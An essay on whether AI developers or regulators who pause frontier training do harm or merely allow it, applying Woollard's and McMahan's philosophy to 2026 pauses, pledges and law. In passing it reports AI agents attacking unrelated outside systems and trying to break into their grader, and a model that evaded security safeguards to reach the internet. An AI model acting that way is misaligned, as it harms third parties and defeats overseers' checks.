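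A law can bind a developer that ignores the good example of others. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act. These rules require developers of the most capable systems to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But a duty to publish a plan is a rather weak barrier, because it stops a dangerous release only if somebody acts on what the plan reveals.

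Anthropic also hoped that when its models reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It says this did not happen. Its models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more capable models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic found that governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth.

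The evidence on recruits and customers is anecdotal. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

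A company at the front knows more about what the newest systems can do, so officials may have more reason to listen to it. This influence could fade if the company fell behind, but laws it had helped inform would stay in force and still apply to its rivals.

### Talent, computing power and market share

A careful company's researchers, chips and customers are not available to a less careful one. If the careful company had to stop, its researchers might leave, rivals might rent its computing power, and its customers might switch to another model. The less careful developer would then reach dangerous capabilities sooner and have more money for its next system.

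Staying in front is a weaker kind of protection than a repair or a classifier, because it only delays the rival. Whether it protects anyone also depends on what would otherwise have happened. Some of the people who joined a safety-focused laboratory might have gone to a careless one, but others might never have worked on advanced AI.

Anthropic's slowdown has not yet tested these effects. Constantin reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability leads. So a company can slow its capabilities work and still employ the people who did it.

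Customers also had little reason to leave, since Anthropic kept releasing new products. According to Tech Trenches, the company's share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines, though fund managers also had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major index. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A year-long halt ordered by a regulator would make those losses much more likely, and staff who wanted to build new models would have a good reason to leave.

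### Harm that starts with the leaders

The most serious incidents of 2026 began at leading companies. Amodei describes one in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked outside computer systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

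The head of a company that competes with OpenAI fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He includes his own company in the warning.

These incidents count against the barrier argument. They make it harder to say which developers are safety-focused, since that depends on conduct, and they show that a leading developer's work can start a harmful sequence as well as interrupt one. Halting the work might remove a barrier against other developers' AI, but it would also stop a danger at its source. A defender could answer that less careful developers would have had worse incidents in the same position. That may be true, but nobody can compare the records unless other developers disclose their incidents too.

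A leading developer may also speed up those behind it. Amodei acknowledges a "real tension", because being ahead gives a company more influence but "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects more strongly that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to join it. A rival that sees a new capability knows it is possible and has a commercial reason to match it.

If this is right, a lead provides time for safety work but also shortens the time available, so its overall effect could be good or bad. Amodei thinks that Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, and he points out that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These sacrifices are evidence that the company is sincere, but not of how quickly its rivals would have moved without it.

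### What the pauses of 2026 can show

Leading developers held themselves back several times in 2026, so we can check whether their rivals gained. The delay to Mythos, which ended in June, has had the most time to show its effects. Amodei believed that Anthropic had lost a large part of its lead because of it. Yet in September, Karpf still described Anthropic as winning the AI race and beating OpenAI at its own game. He was judging mainly by business results, but the case suggests that a careful company can give up a few months and remain among the leaders.

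Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so at least one rival kept launching products that month. But Anthropic, which stood to gain from the delay, is also a leading developer that describes itself as careful, and it must have done most of the work on that model before the delay.

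Much of Anthropic's other work continued during its own delay, which runs from November until January at the earliest. UA.News reports that smaller experiments will make up for some of the lost time. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt from the 14-day wait. The company also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The company had already told investors in October that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

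Google DeepMind announced a leap in its Gemini models on 29 November, one day before Anthropic announced the delay, and credited the leap to AI that helps to improve AI. The delay had begun only that month, so it can't have contributed much. In December it was still too early for the delay to affect finished products, because Anthropic would still have been training the postponed model even if it had started on time.

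The pauses show that leading companies can tolerate short delays, but not that a long one would be safe. A company that pauses voluntarily can choose when to start and can resume work if the delay becomes too damaging, whereas a company under a regulator's order can't. Both leaders also slowed down within a few months of each other, which would have hidden some of what either lost. Because catastrophic misuse is rare, a few months without it are weak evidence that nobody lost any protection.

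### Taking away a barrier and never building one

Woollard distinguishes withdrawing a barrier from never providing one, so it matters which of these protections already exist. Software repairs, classifiers in rivals' products and disclosure laws do, and an order to stop training new models would remove none of them. A future model might give defenders a head start, and researchers might discover safety methods by studying it, but neither protection exists yet.

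A developer that pauses its own work therefore mostly fails to build new barriers. It is like the bystander in *Stayback*, who could move a rock into the path of the car but doesn't. A regulator who halts the developer is more like someone who holds the bystander back. Holding him back is a positive act, but it contributes to the death only because the rock is then missing from the car's path. On Woollard's test, holding him back merely allows the death, unless the person in the car had the right kind of claim to have the rock put there.

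Some protections are harder to classify because they need continuous work. If several people are holding a safety net by hand and let go, it falls even though nobody has taken it. A programme that gives defenders early access to new models also depends on continuous work, and so does a company's lead, which disappears if the company stops while others continue. Whether a regulator removes a barrier of this kind can depend on how broad its order is. Closing an access programme that defenders were already using would remove an existing barrier, but if the order only stopped the company from training its next model, the programme could continue with the current one.

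It is doubtful whether a safety-focused developer's lead counts as a protective barrier. The lead exists now and an order could end it, but it prevents harm only if the company uses the time or influences its rivals. It is mostly a chance to build barriers, though it is sometimes a barrier already.

### Why a joint slowdown is different

If every leading developer slows down together, the less careful ones can't take the lead while the careful ones wait. Suppose a careful laboratory is three months ahead and everyone stops for a year. At the end, the laboratory is still three months ahead, so any protection that depends on its lead remains, and everyone has had another year to develop safety methods and repair software.

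In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They said that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to pace progress deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Fortune (2026), they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later.

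Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Every laboratory might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

Competitive pressure explains why companies don't slow down alone, but it doesn't show that the public would be less safe if one did. A company that paused could lose a great deal of money without anyone else losing a protection. The employees' statement is therefore good evidence that slowing down alone is costly to the company, but only weak evidence that the company's lead is a protective barrier.

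Amodei's September essay proposes that AI companies slow down together. Companies would first give outside evaluators, who could then check whether each company keeps its promises, the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would provide this time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead.

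According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair as long as each company only waits for the others, but it would no longer hold if a law required all of them to slow down.

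A joint slowdown preserves the careful developers' lead only if it includes the less careful ones. An agreement among American companies could bind everyone near the front and still let a less careful laboratory abroad catch up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China partly for this reason. But Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown and that Chinese state media described it as an attempt to contain China. American companies that agreed to pause together might also break competition law, and according to Lawfare, this worry already discourages them from cooperating on safety.

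Whether careful developers keep their lead also depends on the kind of limit. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz describes these limits as evolving over time. If all developers slow down at the same rate, the gap between them stays roughly the same. Under a fixed ceiling, the leaders stop when they reach it and the others catch up. The careful developers would then lose their lead, but if the ceiling were low enough that no system below it was dangerous, the public would not need that lead for protection.

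## Who has a claim to the protection a careful developer provides

If a careful developer's work protects people, ending it is like driving a car out of the path of a boulder it would have stopped. In Woollard's Drive-Away cases, whether driving away does harm or allows it depends on whose car it is. To classify a slowdown, we therefore need to know who has a claim to the protection it ends. Nobody seems to have applied Woollard's test to AI in print, so what follows extends her account, and she might not accept all of it.

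In an imaginary case, a careful developer runs a free service that uses its current model to find security flaws in hospitals' software. It is also training a more capable model and is three months ahead of a less careful rival. Some of this work stops, criminals use the rival's model to disable a hospital's computers, and patients die.

### What can belong to anyone

Belonging, as Woollard uses the word, covers things you own, rent or borrow, but not things you merely need.

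The developer's models, computers and scanning service can all belong to it in this sense. Its researchers' time fits less neatly. The company is rather like someone who has rented a car, because it directs their work for now but they can resign, so it can't give the public a lasting claim to that work. Once a hospital has installed a repair, the repaired software belongs to the hospital. Undoing the repair would be like taking Victor's car, but pausing training would not undo it.

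The three-month lead is harder to own because it is a relation between two companies. The rival can close the gap by working harder, without taking anything from the developer. If the lead belonged to the developer or the public, its owner would have a say over how fast the rival's staff and computers could work. Woollard holds that authority over your own things gives you no authority over other people's. She explains why the absence of Victor's car is part of the harmful sequence by appealing to the default that others leave our property alone while we are using it. Competitive industries have no similar default that the company in front stays there.

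An official who grabs a runner's shirt wrongs her, even though she doesn't own her lead. A developer might have a similar complaint against a regulator that held it back for no good reason. But that complaint would belong to the developer. Other people can't claim the developer's lead just because they wanted it to stay ahead, as spectators can't claim a runner's lead because they wanted her to win.

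The public's need for protection does not give it the right kind of claim. Woollard borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a man will be disfigured unless he has an expensive operation. He grabs a wealthy stranger's wallet to pay for it, and the stranger chases him and takes the wallet back. Woollard thinks the stranger merely allows the disfigurement, however badly the man needed the money.

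Need can still create a duty to help. According to Blair, Woollard thinks we must normally make substantial one-off sacrifices to save strangers when we are personally involved in an emergency, and smaller regular contributions towards ongoing need. A developer that could easily stop an attack on a hospital may therefore act very badly by refusing, but on Woollard's test it would be allowing the harm rather than doing it.

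### What developers have promised

A promise could give the public a claim even to something that nobody owns. A neighbour can promise Victor that there will always be a car above his house, and a company could in principle promise to stay ahead of its careless rivals. So it matters what developers have promised.

The best-known pledge is in the Charter that OpenAI adopted in its early years. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", the company promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its stated reason for the pledge is the fear that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

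OpenAI's promise of restraint is loose. The company would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements", and a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise doesn't name anyone else to judge whether a rival is close enough or shares the right values, and a company can usually find grounds to doubt a competitor's values.

OpenAI also writes in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This is the closest it comes to promising to lead. But it presents leadership as a means of being effective, and its pledge to assist a safer project shows that it was prepared to give up the lead. It adds that it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build AGI that benefits everyone. No reader of the Charter could reasonably conclude that OpenAI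 had promised to stay ahead whatever happened.

It is unclear how far the pledge still stands. OpenAI had the Charter on its website in late June 2026, but two months earlier Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, had set out five principles that neither repeat nor withdraw the pledge. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described those principles as guiding its work. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets the last one, adaptability, as reserving the right to change course. Altman did promise to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, so by his own standard the pledge remains in force until OpenAI announces otherwise, though it would be unwise to rely on it.

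OpenAI's later statements also favour restraint. Altman expects periods in which the company will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". In November 2026 OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that cost humanity control of its future. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company asked other leading developers to make "the same commitment", which suggests that it regards its declaration as more than a preference.

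OpenAI has also argued against having a single winner. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI wants developers to keep competing while they agree on safety standards. A company with this view has not promised the public that it will keep other developers behind it.

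Altman said in September that "pacing" does not mean "stopping" and that progress would continue to be rapid, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. But that is a forecast about the industry, and he also accepted that pacing means going more slowly than OpenAI could. Anthropic dropped its broader pledge to pause but still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, which would use up its lead.

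These commitments do not support the claim that a pause takes away a protection the public was owed, because a developer that slows down for safety is doing roughly what it promised. They could support a complaint against a developer that refuses to slow down. If OpenAI had promised to stand aside for a safer project and then raced past it and caused a disaster, the missing barrier would have been the restraint it had promised.

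This only works if the promises gave the public a claim. Normally, the person who receives a promise can hold the promisor to it or release him from it. Nobody accepted the Charter on humanity's behalf, and companies have rewritten their safety policies without asking anyone's permission. They seem to regard these policies as statements of policy rather than promises. But a company that uses a public pledge to win trust, staff and customers can't later dismiss it as a private memo. This seems right where the pledge is precise, but the Charter's pledge probably isn't precise enough to show that anyone had a claim to a particular protection.

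### Reliance

People can also come to depend on a protection that nobody promised them. In Woollard's example, villagers depend on another man's money, but on her view he only allows them to go hungry when he takes it back.

English negligence law addresses a similar problem. Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, a claimant seeking compensation from a protective service such as the police must generally show that it caused harm and did not just fail to protect him, even though the service has statutory duties to protect the public. It would be surprising if a private company that merely hoped to make the world safer owed strangers more than such a service does.

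The law makes an exception for someone who has assumed a responsibility towards the claimant. Will Malcomson's *Negligence duty of care omissions* explains that such a person must take reasonable steps to confer a benefit, and that if the claimant relies on them, the case is no longer one of pure omission. This looks more generous than Woollard's view, though perhaps only slightly, because a defendant who assumes a responsibility does something much like promising, whereas the man with the bank account undertook nothing towards the villagers.

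Suppose a developer agreed to scan a hospital's software, and the hospital dismissed its own security staff as a result. The hospital then has a claim that doesn't rest on need alone, and the developer would do harm by stopping without warning. A member of the public who feels safer because a careful company is leading AI development has no such claim, because he has given nothing up and the company has made him no commitment.

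### Charitable assets and public money

OpenAI's history provides a more promising basis for a claim. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, the company began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and split in October 2025 into a foundation and a for-profit business. The foundation owns about a quarter of the business's stock. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had obtained concessions to ensure that charitable assets are used for their intended purpose.

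The people who run a charity hold its assets for the sake of its mission. OpenAI went further, writing in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary must manage something for another's benefit, as a trustee manages money for a child. If we take the phrase literally, humanity has a claim to OpenAI's resources that rests on more than need. A trustee who took away a shield the trust had bought for the child would be doing much the same thing Bob did when he took Victor's car.

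A trust's beneficiary is entitled to faithful management, not to any particular investment. Trustees who sell shares that have become too risky take nothing from the beneficiary. OpenAI's mission is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and that mission could require halting a dangerous training run. The public's claim would be stronger if directors shut down a defensive service to enrich themselves.

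OpenAI's critics worry instead that the company will go too fast. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of its first year under the new structure, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, which has strong reasons to maximise investors' returns. If the critics are right, the charitable claim gives the public more reason to complain when OpenAI goes too fast than when it slows down.

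The for-profit business is a public benefit corporation, so it must consider interests other than its shareholders'. According to Mint, its board decides how to weigh those interests. A right to have your interests considered is much weaker than a claim to a barrier.

Public funding could give people a claim if it paid for a specific protection. If a health service pays a developer to scan hospital software for three years, the hospitals have a contractual claim to the scans. General support gives the public a much weaker claim. A city that helps a bakery with its rent may insist that the baker spend the money on rent, but this help doesn't entitle the city to the bakery's bread.

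### A debt for creating the danger

As the gun cases showed, a developer can't excuse removing its own models' safeguards by saying it owned them. But slowing down leaves those safeguards in place, and the barrier argument is about the danger from other people's systems.

A leading developer may also have helped to create that second danger. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland use "contribution-based responsibilities" for the duties that rich people have because they helped bring about the plight of the poor. By analogy, a developer that sped up its rivals has a duty to the people those rivals endanger because of what it did, not only because of what those people need.

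Suppose Bob loosened the boulder and then parked his car beneath it. Owning the car does not justify driving it away. If he drives away and the boulder kills Victor, he has done harm by loosening the boulder. A developer whose work gave a careless rival dangerous capabilities would be in a similar position, though it is much harder to show that one company's progress caused another's than to show who loosened a boulder.

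But the debt does not require the developer to stay ahead of its rivals. A company could meet it by helping to defend people against its rivals' models, or by no longer speeding those rivals up, so slowing down might be part of meeting it. The debt does count against a developer that stops everything, including its defensive work, and leaves a race it helped start. Anthropic did not do this, since its safety work continued during its delay.

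### When the developer slows itself down

Suppose first that the careful developer postpones training its more capable model, which would have found the flaw the criminals used. Like the bystander in *Stayback*, the developer fails to put a barrier in place. Its failure to train the model and the model's absence are both background conditions, unless people normally take the protection for granted or have a claim to it. If neither is true, the developer allows the deaths.

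Suppose the developer shuts down the scanning service, which was already protecting hospitals. This is like Bob driving away his own car. Shutting the service down is a positive fact, but it matters only because the service is then absent. Shutting down a service that could not have found the flaw would have made no difference. The service belonged to the developer, so its absence is a background condition, and the developer allows the harm here too. Withdrawing the service may still need more justification than never offering it.

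If a hospital had a contract for the scans, or had relied on the developer's promise to provide them, it has a claim to them that doesn't depend on need. The absence of the service then becomes part of the sequence leading to harm, and the developer does the harm rather than allowing it. None of the public commitments to restraint has this effect. So a developer that slows its own training will nearly always allow whatever harm its rivals' systems then do, though allowing it for a trivial reason could still be wrong.

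### When a regulator stops the developer

Now suppose that a regulator orders the developer to shut down the scanning service. The service belongs to the developer, a third party, rather than to the regulator or the hospitals. So the regulator can't say, as Bob could, that it is only withdrawing its own help.

In a note to her 2013 article, Woollard considers resources provided by third parties. If the provider intends the victim to use a resource, she counts it as the victim's. If the provider has no such intention and the victim isn't using it, she counts it as the agent's, even though the agent doesn't own it. Suppose a neighbour parks his car above Victor to shield him. Bob does harm if he takes the car. If the neighbour merely happened to leave it there and Victor isn't using it, Bob allows the harm by taking it, though he may also be stealing.

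By offering the service to the hospitals, the developer has authorised its use for their protection, so the absence of the service is relatively substantial. A regulator that orders the service shut down therefore does harm, while a developer that closes it merely allows the deaths. This may seem odd because the patients die in both cases, but a neighbour's right to take back a car he has lent doesn't give Bob a right to take it.

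A government that persuades a developer to stop is therefore in a different position from one that compels it. If the developer is really free to refuse, it makes the decision to withdraw the service. If the government threatens to close the developer unless it agrees to stop, the threat works much like an order.

The regulator's legal power over the developer's property may help to justify the harm without turning it into a harm that the regulator merely allowed. Woollard accepts that your garden can still be yours even if you must let the council dig it up to maintain public utilities. By the same reasoning, the scanning service still belongs to the developer when a regulator lawfully closes it, and is still set aside for the hospitals.

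An order to stop training is less likely to count as doing harm. The developer can't authorise anyone to use its lead, because the lead doesn't belong to it. Its ordinary business may keep customers away from a careless rival, but that is a side effect, like the shelter Victor gets from a car somebody happened to leave on the hill. Even if the developer wants the public to benefit from its success, that doesn't set anything aside for the public's use.

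The model in training is a harder case, because it doesn't yet protect anyone. Woollard discusses removing a barrier and preventing one from forming together, so the model being unfinished doesn't settle whether stopping its training does harm. Suppose the neighbour is driving up the hill to park his car above Victor, as he has agreed to do, and Bob blocks the road. Bob seems to do harm. Similarly, if the developer had already agreed to give hospitals the new model before anyone else, a regulator that stopped the training might do harm by keeping it from them. If the developer had only a general hope that the model would be useful for defence, the regulator would not be taking away any particular protection.

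### The comparison with trade agreements

The closest published use of the test on public policy is Woollard's discussion of unfavourable trade agreements. Whether the agreements counted as doing harm or allowing it depended on whether the poor or the rich countries had a claim to the barrier.

The verdict could go either way in trade policy. Suppose a poor country's tariff shields its farmers from subsidised imports, and a rich country makes it drop the tariff. This is rather like taking Victor's car, because the tariff was the poor country's own policy. If the rich country instead stops buying the farmers' crops, it withdraws its own trade, as Bob withdrew his own car.

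The comparison supports applying the test to governments and whole populations. It also shows that, under the test, being poor isn't enough to give people a claim to a barrier, so being in danger isn't enough to give the public a claim to a careful developer's work.

But the trade case involves only two parties. When a regulator halts a developer, there are three, because the barrier belongs to the developer and not to the regulator or the people who need protection. Whether the halt does harm or allows it therefore depends on authorisation, which she does not mention in discussing trade. The governments of poor countries also sign trade agreements, even if they have little choice, whereas most of the people exposed by a halt would have no part in the decision, particularly if they lived abroad.

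The most important difference is that the barrier itself may be dangerous. A tariff may raise the price of food, but it can't escape human control, as developers themselves fear advanced AI systems could. That makes it doubtful whether a developer is entitled to protect the public by building such systems.

### Can a developer authorise a dangerous protection?

The 2015 version of Woollard's test requires a third party to have authorised the protection *legitimately*, whereas the version in her 2013 note depends only on what the provider intends. The legitimacy requirement matters a great deal for AI, because a careful developer may intend to protect people by means that put them at risk without their consent.

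There is a good case that a careful developer whose work makes everybody safer on balance is entitled to offer that protection, even if some of the people it might endanger haven't agreed to it. Most protections carry some risk. The neighbour's car might be knocked onto Victor when the boulder hits it, but Bob couldn't excuse taking the car by saying that Victor had never consented to that risk, since Victor would obviously have accepted it. Woollard allows that people may impose on one another in small ways without asking, for example by speaking, which makes other people's eardrums vibrate. If every protection needed the agreement of everyone it might endanger, there would be hardly any public protection.

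The case against is that the developer has authority over the computers and models it owns, but not over other people's bodies. Suppose the neighbour can stop the boulder only with a truckload of explosives, which might destroy the whole village, including houses the boulder would have missed. He has the right to risk his truck but not the village. If Amodei is right about the damage that groups of AI agents could do, frontier training looks more like the explosives than the car.

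Developers have also said that such decisions are not theirs alone. OpenAI argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Altman wrote in 2026 that key decisions about AI should not be "just made by AI labs". A company that believes this can't consistently claim that its decision alone makes the risk legitimate.

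The argument that everyone is safer on balance also depends on somebody's estimate. If the developer makes that estimate, it does so while earning money by continuing. Victor can see the boulder and the car, and we can be fairly sure what he would choose. But people who disagree about whether advanced AI will kill them would not all choose the same thing.

The objection is convincing when a protection requires training much more capable models, but not in every case. Scanning software with an existing model adds little danger, so the developer can legitimately offer it without consulting the public. Training a far more powerful system to stay ahead of a rival could endanger everybody, including people who would gain nothing from it. If anyone can accept that risk for the public, it is presumably a government acting through some public process, and a government that orders a halt has declined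 to accept it.

None of the people who might die because of the halt had authorised the developer to take the risk for them, although some might have preferred to take it and those abroad had no vote on their own government's or anyone else's refusal. Without legitimate authorisation, the model in training doesn't count as theirs, even if the developer had set it aside for their defence. A regulator that bans the training run but leaves the scanning service open therefore probably allows whatever harm follows. If it also closes the scanning service, it does harm to the hospitals that were using it.

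## How other accounts of barrier removal classify AI restraint

Woollard's test treats a regulator who closes a careful developer's scanning service differently from a developer who closes it. Philosophers who reject the test would classify some of these decisions another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four main views of removing a barrier: that it always does harm, that it always allows harm, that it depends on the case, and that it does neither. Applying these accounts to AI extends them, as it extended Woollard's.

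### The view that removing a barrier always does harm

For Quinn, an agent does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if it is a failure to act. The rescue worker who drives past Charlie is acting, but the driving matters only because it explains why he didn't free Charlie, so he allows the harm. Someone who pulls away a net contributes most directly by pulling it away, so he does harm. For Bennett, an agent does harm if most of the ways they could have behaved would not have led to it. Most of the things a person could do beside a net would leave it in place, so Bennett also counts pulling it away as doing harm.

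On both views, a developer that never starts a training run allows whatever harm follows, because training a frontier model takes a long and specific effort, and almost anything else the company did would leave the model untrained. But issuing a regulatory order and switching off a service that would otherwise have kept running are both actions, so they count as doing harm.

*Impoverished Village*, a case from McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), makes this hard to accept. As in Blair's example of the cancelled payment, you phone your accountant to stop him giving away money that would save lives, in this case 10 per cent of your income. Although the call is an action, you seem only to have let the villagers die. Quinn suggested that his account might need "special amendments" for withdrawals of this kind, but according to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, he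 never explained them.

One could instead accept that the phone call causes the deaths and conclude that causing death is not always harder to justify than allowing it. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a reply by philosophers at Gothenburg and Oxford, reaches this conclusion. It holds that you let something happen when things go as they would have gone if you had made no decision. A mother who starves her baby therefore lets it die, while a doctor who disconnects a patient causes a death. The reply calls it absurd to forbid people to withdraw aid they were free never to give. If that is right, a developer that was free never to offer a scanning service may also close it, and describing the closure as doing harm adds little to the case against it.

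### The view that removing a barrier always allows harm

Most philosophers read Foot as holding that someone who removes a barrier only lets an existing danger through. Samuel Rickless defends this view. In his case *Hospital*, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save the five. The doctor seems to let the first patient die, not kill him.

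The view has more trouble with McMahan's *Burning Building* cases. A person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath. While the firefighter is busy elsewhere, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper. Rickless thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that a passer-by who moved the net to save five other people would merely allow the jumper to die.

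A regulator who halts a careful developer is much like Rickless's passer-by. She didn't provide the protection, bears no malice towards the people who lose it, and expects the halt to save more lives than it ends. On his account, she allows harm even if she closes the scanning service. But malice can't explain all of our verdicts. In Woollard's cases, the man who needs a net to save his wife has the same motive whether he takes his own net or the falling man's, but only taking the falling man's seems wrong.

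Rickless also has to explain *Gallows*, in which an innocent man stands on a trap door with a noose around his neck and an agent pulls the lever. The trap door was keeping him alive, so opening it looks like removing a barrier. Rickless replies that there was no threat until the agent pulled the lever, so the agent started the harmful sequence.

A danger need not come first, so this reply does not count against a halt to AI work merely because the less careful rival's dangerous model may not exist when the regulator acts. Quinn described a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace and one day rushes off to save some friends instead. He allows the neighbour to die, although it would have been odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger. Woollard concludes that the classification depends on whether the harmful sequence is suitably independent of the agent, not on which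 came first. A rival's project would normally be independent of an order to another developer.

The verdict changes if the shutdown is itself dangerous. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* describes a patient whose body adapts to a drug so much that he dies of shock when the supply stops. Similarly, if hospitals ran their equipment on a developer's model and an abrupt shutdown made the equipment fail, the regulator would have created a new danger. Rickless could treat this case like *Gallows* and say that the regulator did harm.

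### McMahan's three factors

McMahan thinks that some removals do harm and others allow it. He identifies three factors:

- whether the person who removes the protection also provided it;
- whether the protection sustains itself or needs more from the provider;
- whether it is already operating.

Someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection and it either needs further work from them or isn't operating yet. Otherwise, they do harm.

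In a second version of *Burning Building*, the firefighter moves the net to another building to catch two other people. He allows the first person to die, even though the net stands by itself, because it is part of his own rescue effort and hasn't caught anyone yet. The enemy does harm by removing the net because he did not provide it. In *Impoverished Village*, stopping the accountant allows harm because the money is yours and he has not yet sent it.

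A person can also do harm by removing protection he provided himself. In another of McMahan's cases, an earthquake cracks a factory pipe that carries poisonous chemicals, and a worker seals it. A year later he removes the seal, and many people die from drinking poisoned water. He does harm, because the seal was working and required nothing more from him. If it had required constant maintenance and he had stopped maintaining it, he would have allowed the deaths.

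English law draws a similar line. In a 1993 case about Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state, Lord Goff said that a doctor who discontinues life support allows the patient to die, whereas an interloper who maliciously switches off the same machine actively intervenes. Herring (2020), in *Criminal Law*, suggests two justifications for treating the doctor differently. One is that the doctors who connected the patient are only returning him to the position he was in when he arrived. The other is that life support resembles mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, which a doctor can stop giving. A developer that closes its own service could use either argument, but a regulator that forced the closure couldn't.

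### A developer's safety work under the three factors

A repair that a hospital has already installed is like the sealed pipe. It works without further help, so a developer that somehow undid the repair would do harm, even though the developer had supplied it.

The scanning service is also already operating, but it needs the developer's staff and computers. Even if it ran automatically, it would not count as self-sustaining. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* explains that, for McMahan, a protection is not self-sustaining if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". The model in training needs more work and doesn't yet protect anyone. On his account, a developer that stops either the service or the training therefore allows harm.

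A regulator did not provide these protections, so if she closes the scanning service, she does harm, as the enemy did, though her reasons may be far better. A ban on training is harder to classify, because the enemy took away a net already in place beneath a falling man, whereas an unfinished model may be more like a net that somebody is still making and might sell to anyone. If training the model counts as aid in progress, the regulator does harm by stopping it. Otherwise she has withdrawn nothing, and the three factors don't settle whether she does harm or allows it.

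McMahan also allows one person to act on another's behalf, or several people to act as a team. A second firefighter could move the net too. So a government that ran the scanning service could close it and merely allow harm. Similarly, a government that paused a developer at the developer's request would be like a doctor who disconnects someone who has asked to stop giving a patient life support.

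In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Liu (2012) objects that the three factors look like an arbitrary list, and offers a counterexample to the last of them. Two friends are stuck on a mountain in a storm, and one lends the other a fur coat. When it gets so cold that the lender will freeze without the coat, he takes it back and his friend dies. The coat was already keeping the friend warm and needed no further effort, but the lender seems only to let him die. Liu thinks this is because the lender has authority over the coat.

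McMahan could answer that the coat wasn't self-sustaining because it still used the lender's resources. But then this factor depends heavily on ownership. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* objects that what belongs to someone is simply what he may rightfully use, so McMahan is calling some killings "letting die" because he thinks they are permissible. The objection goes too far, because people can use their own property wrongly. A man who snatches back his own net to save its frame from the heat acts terribly, but we can still hold that he allowed the death.

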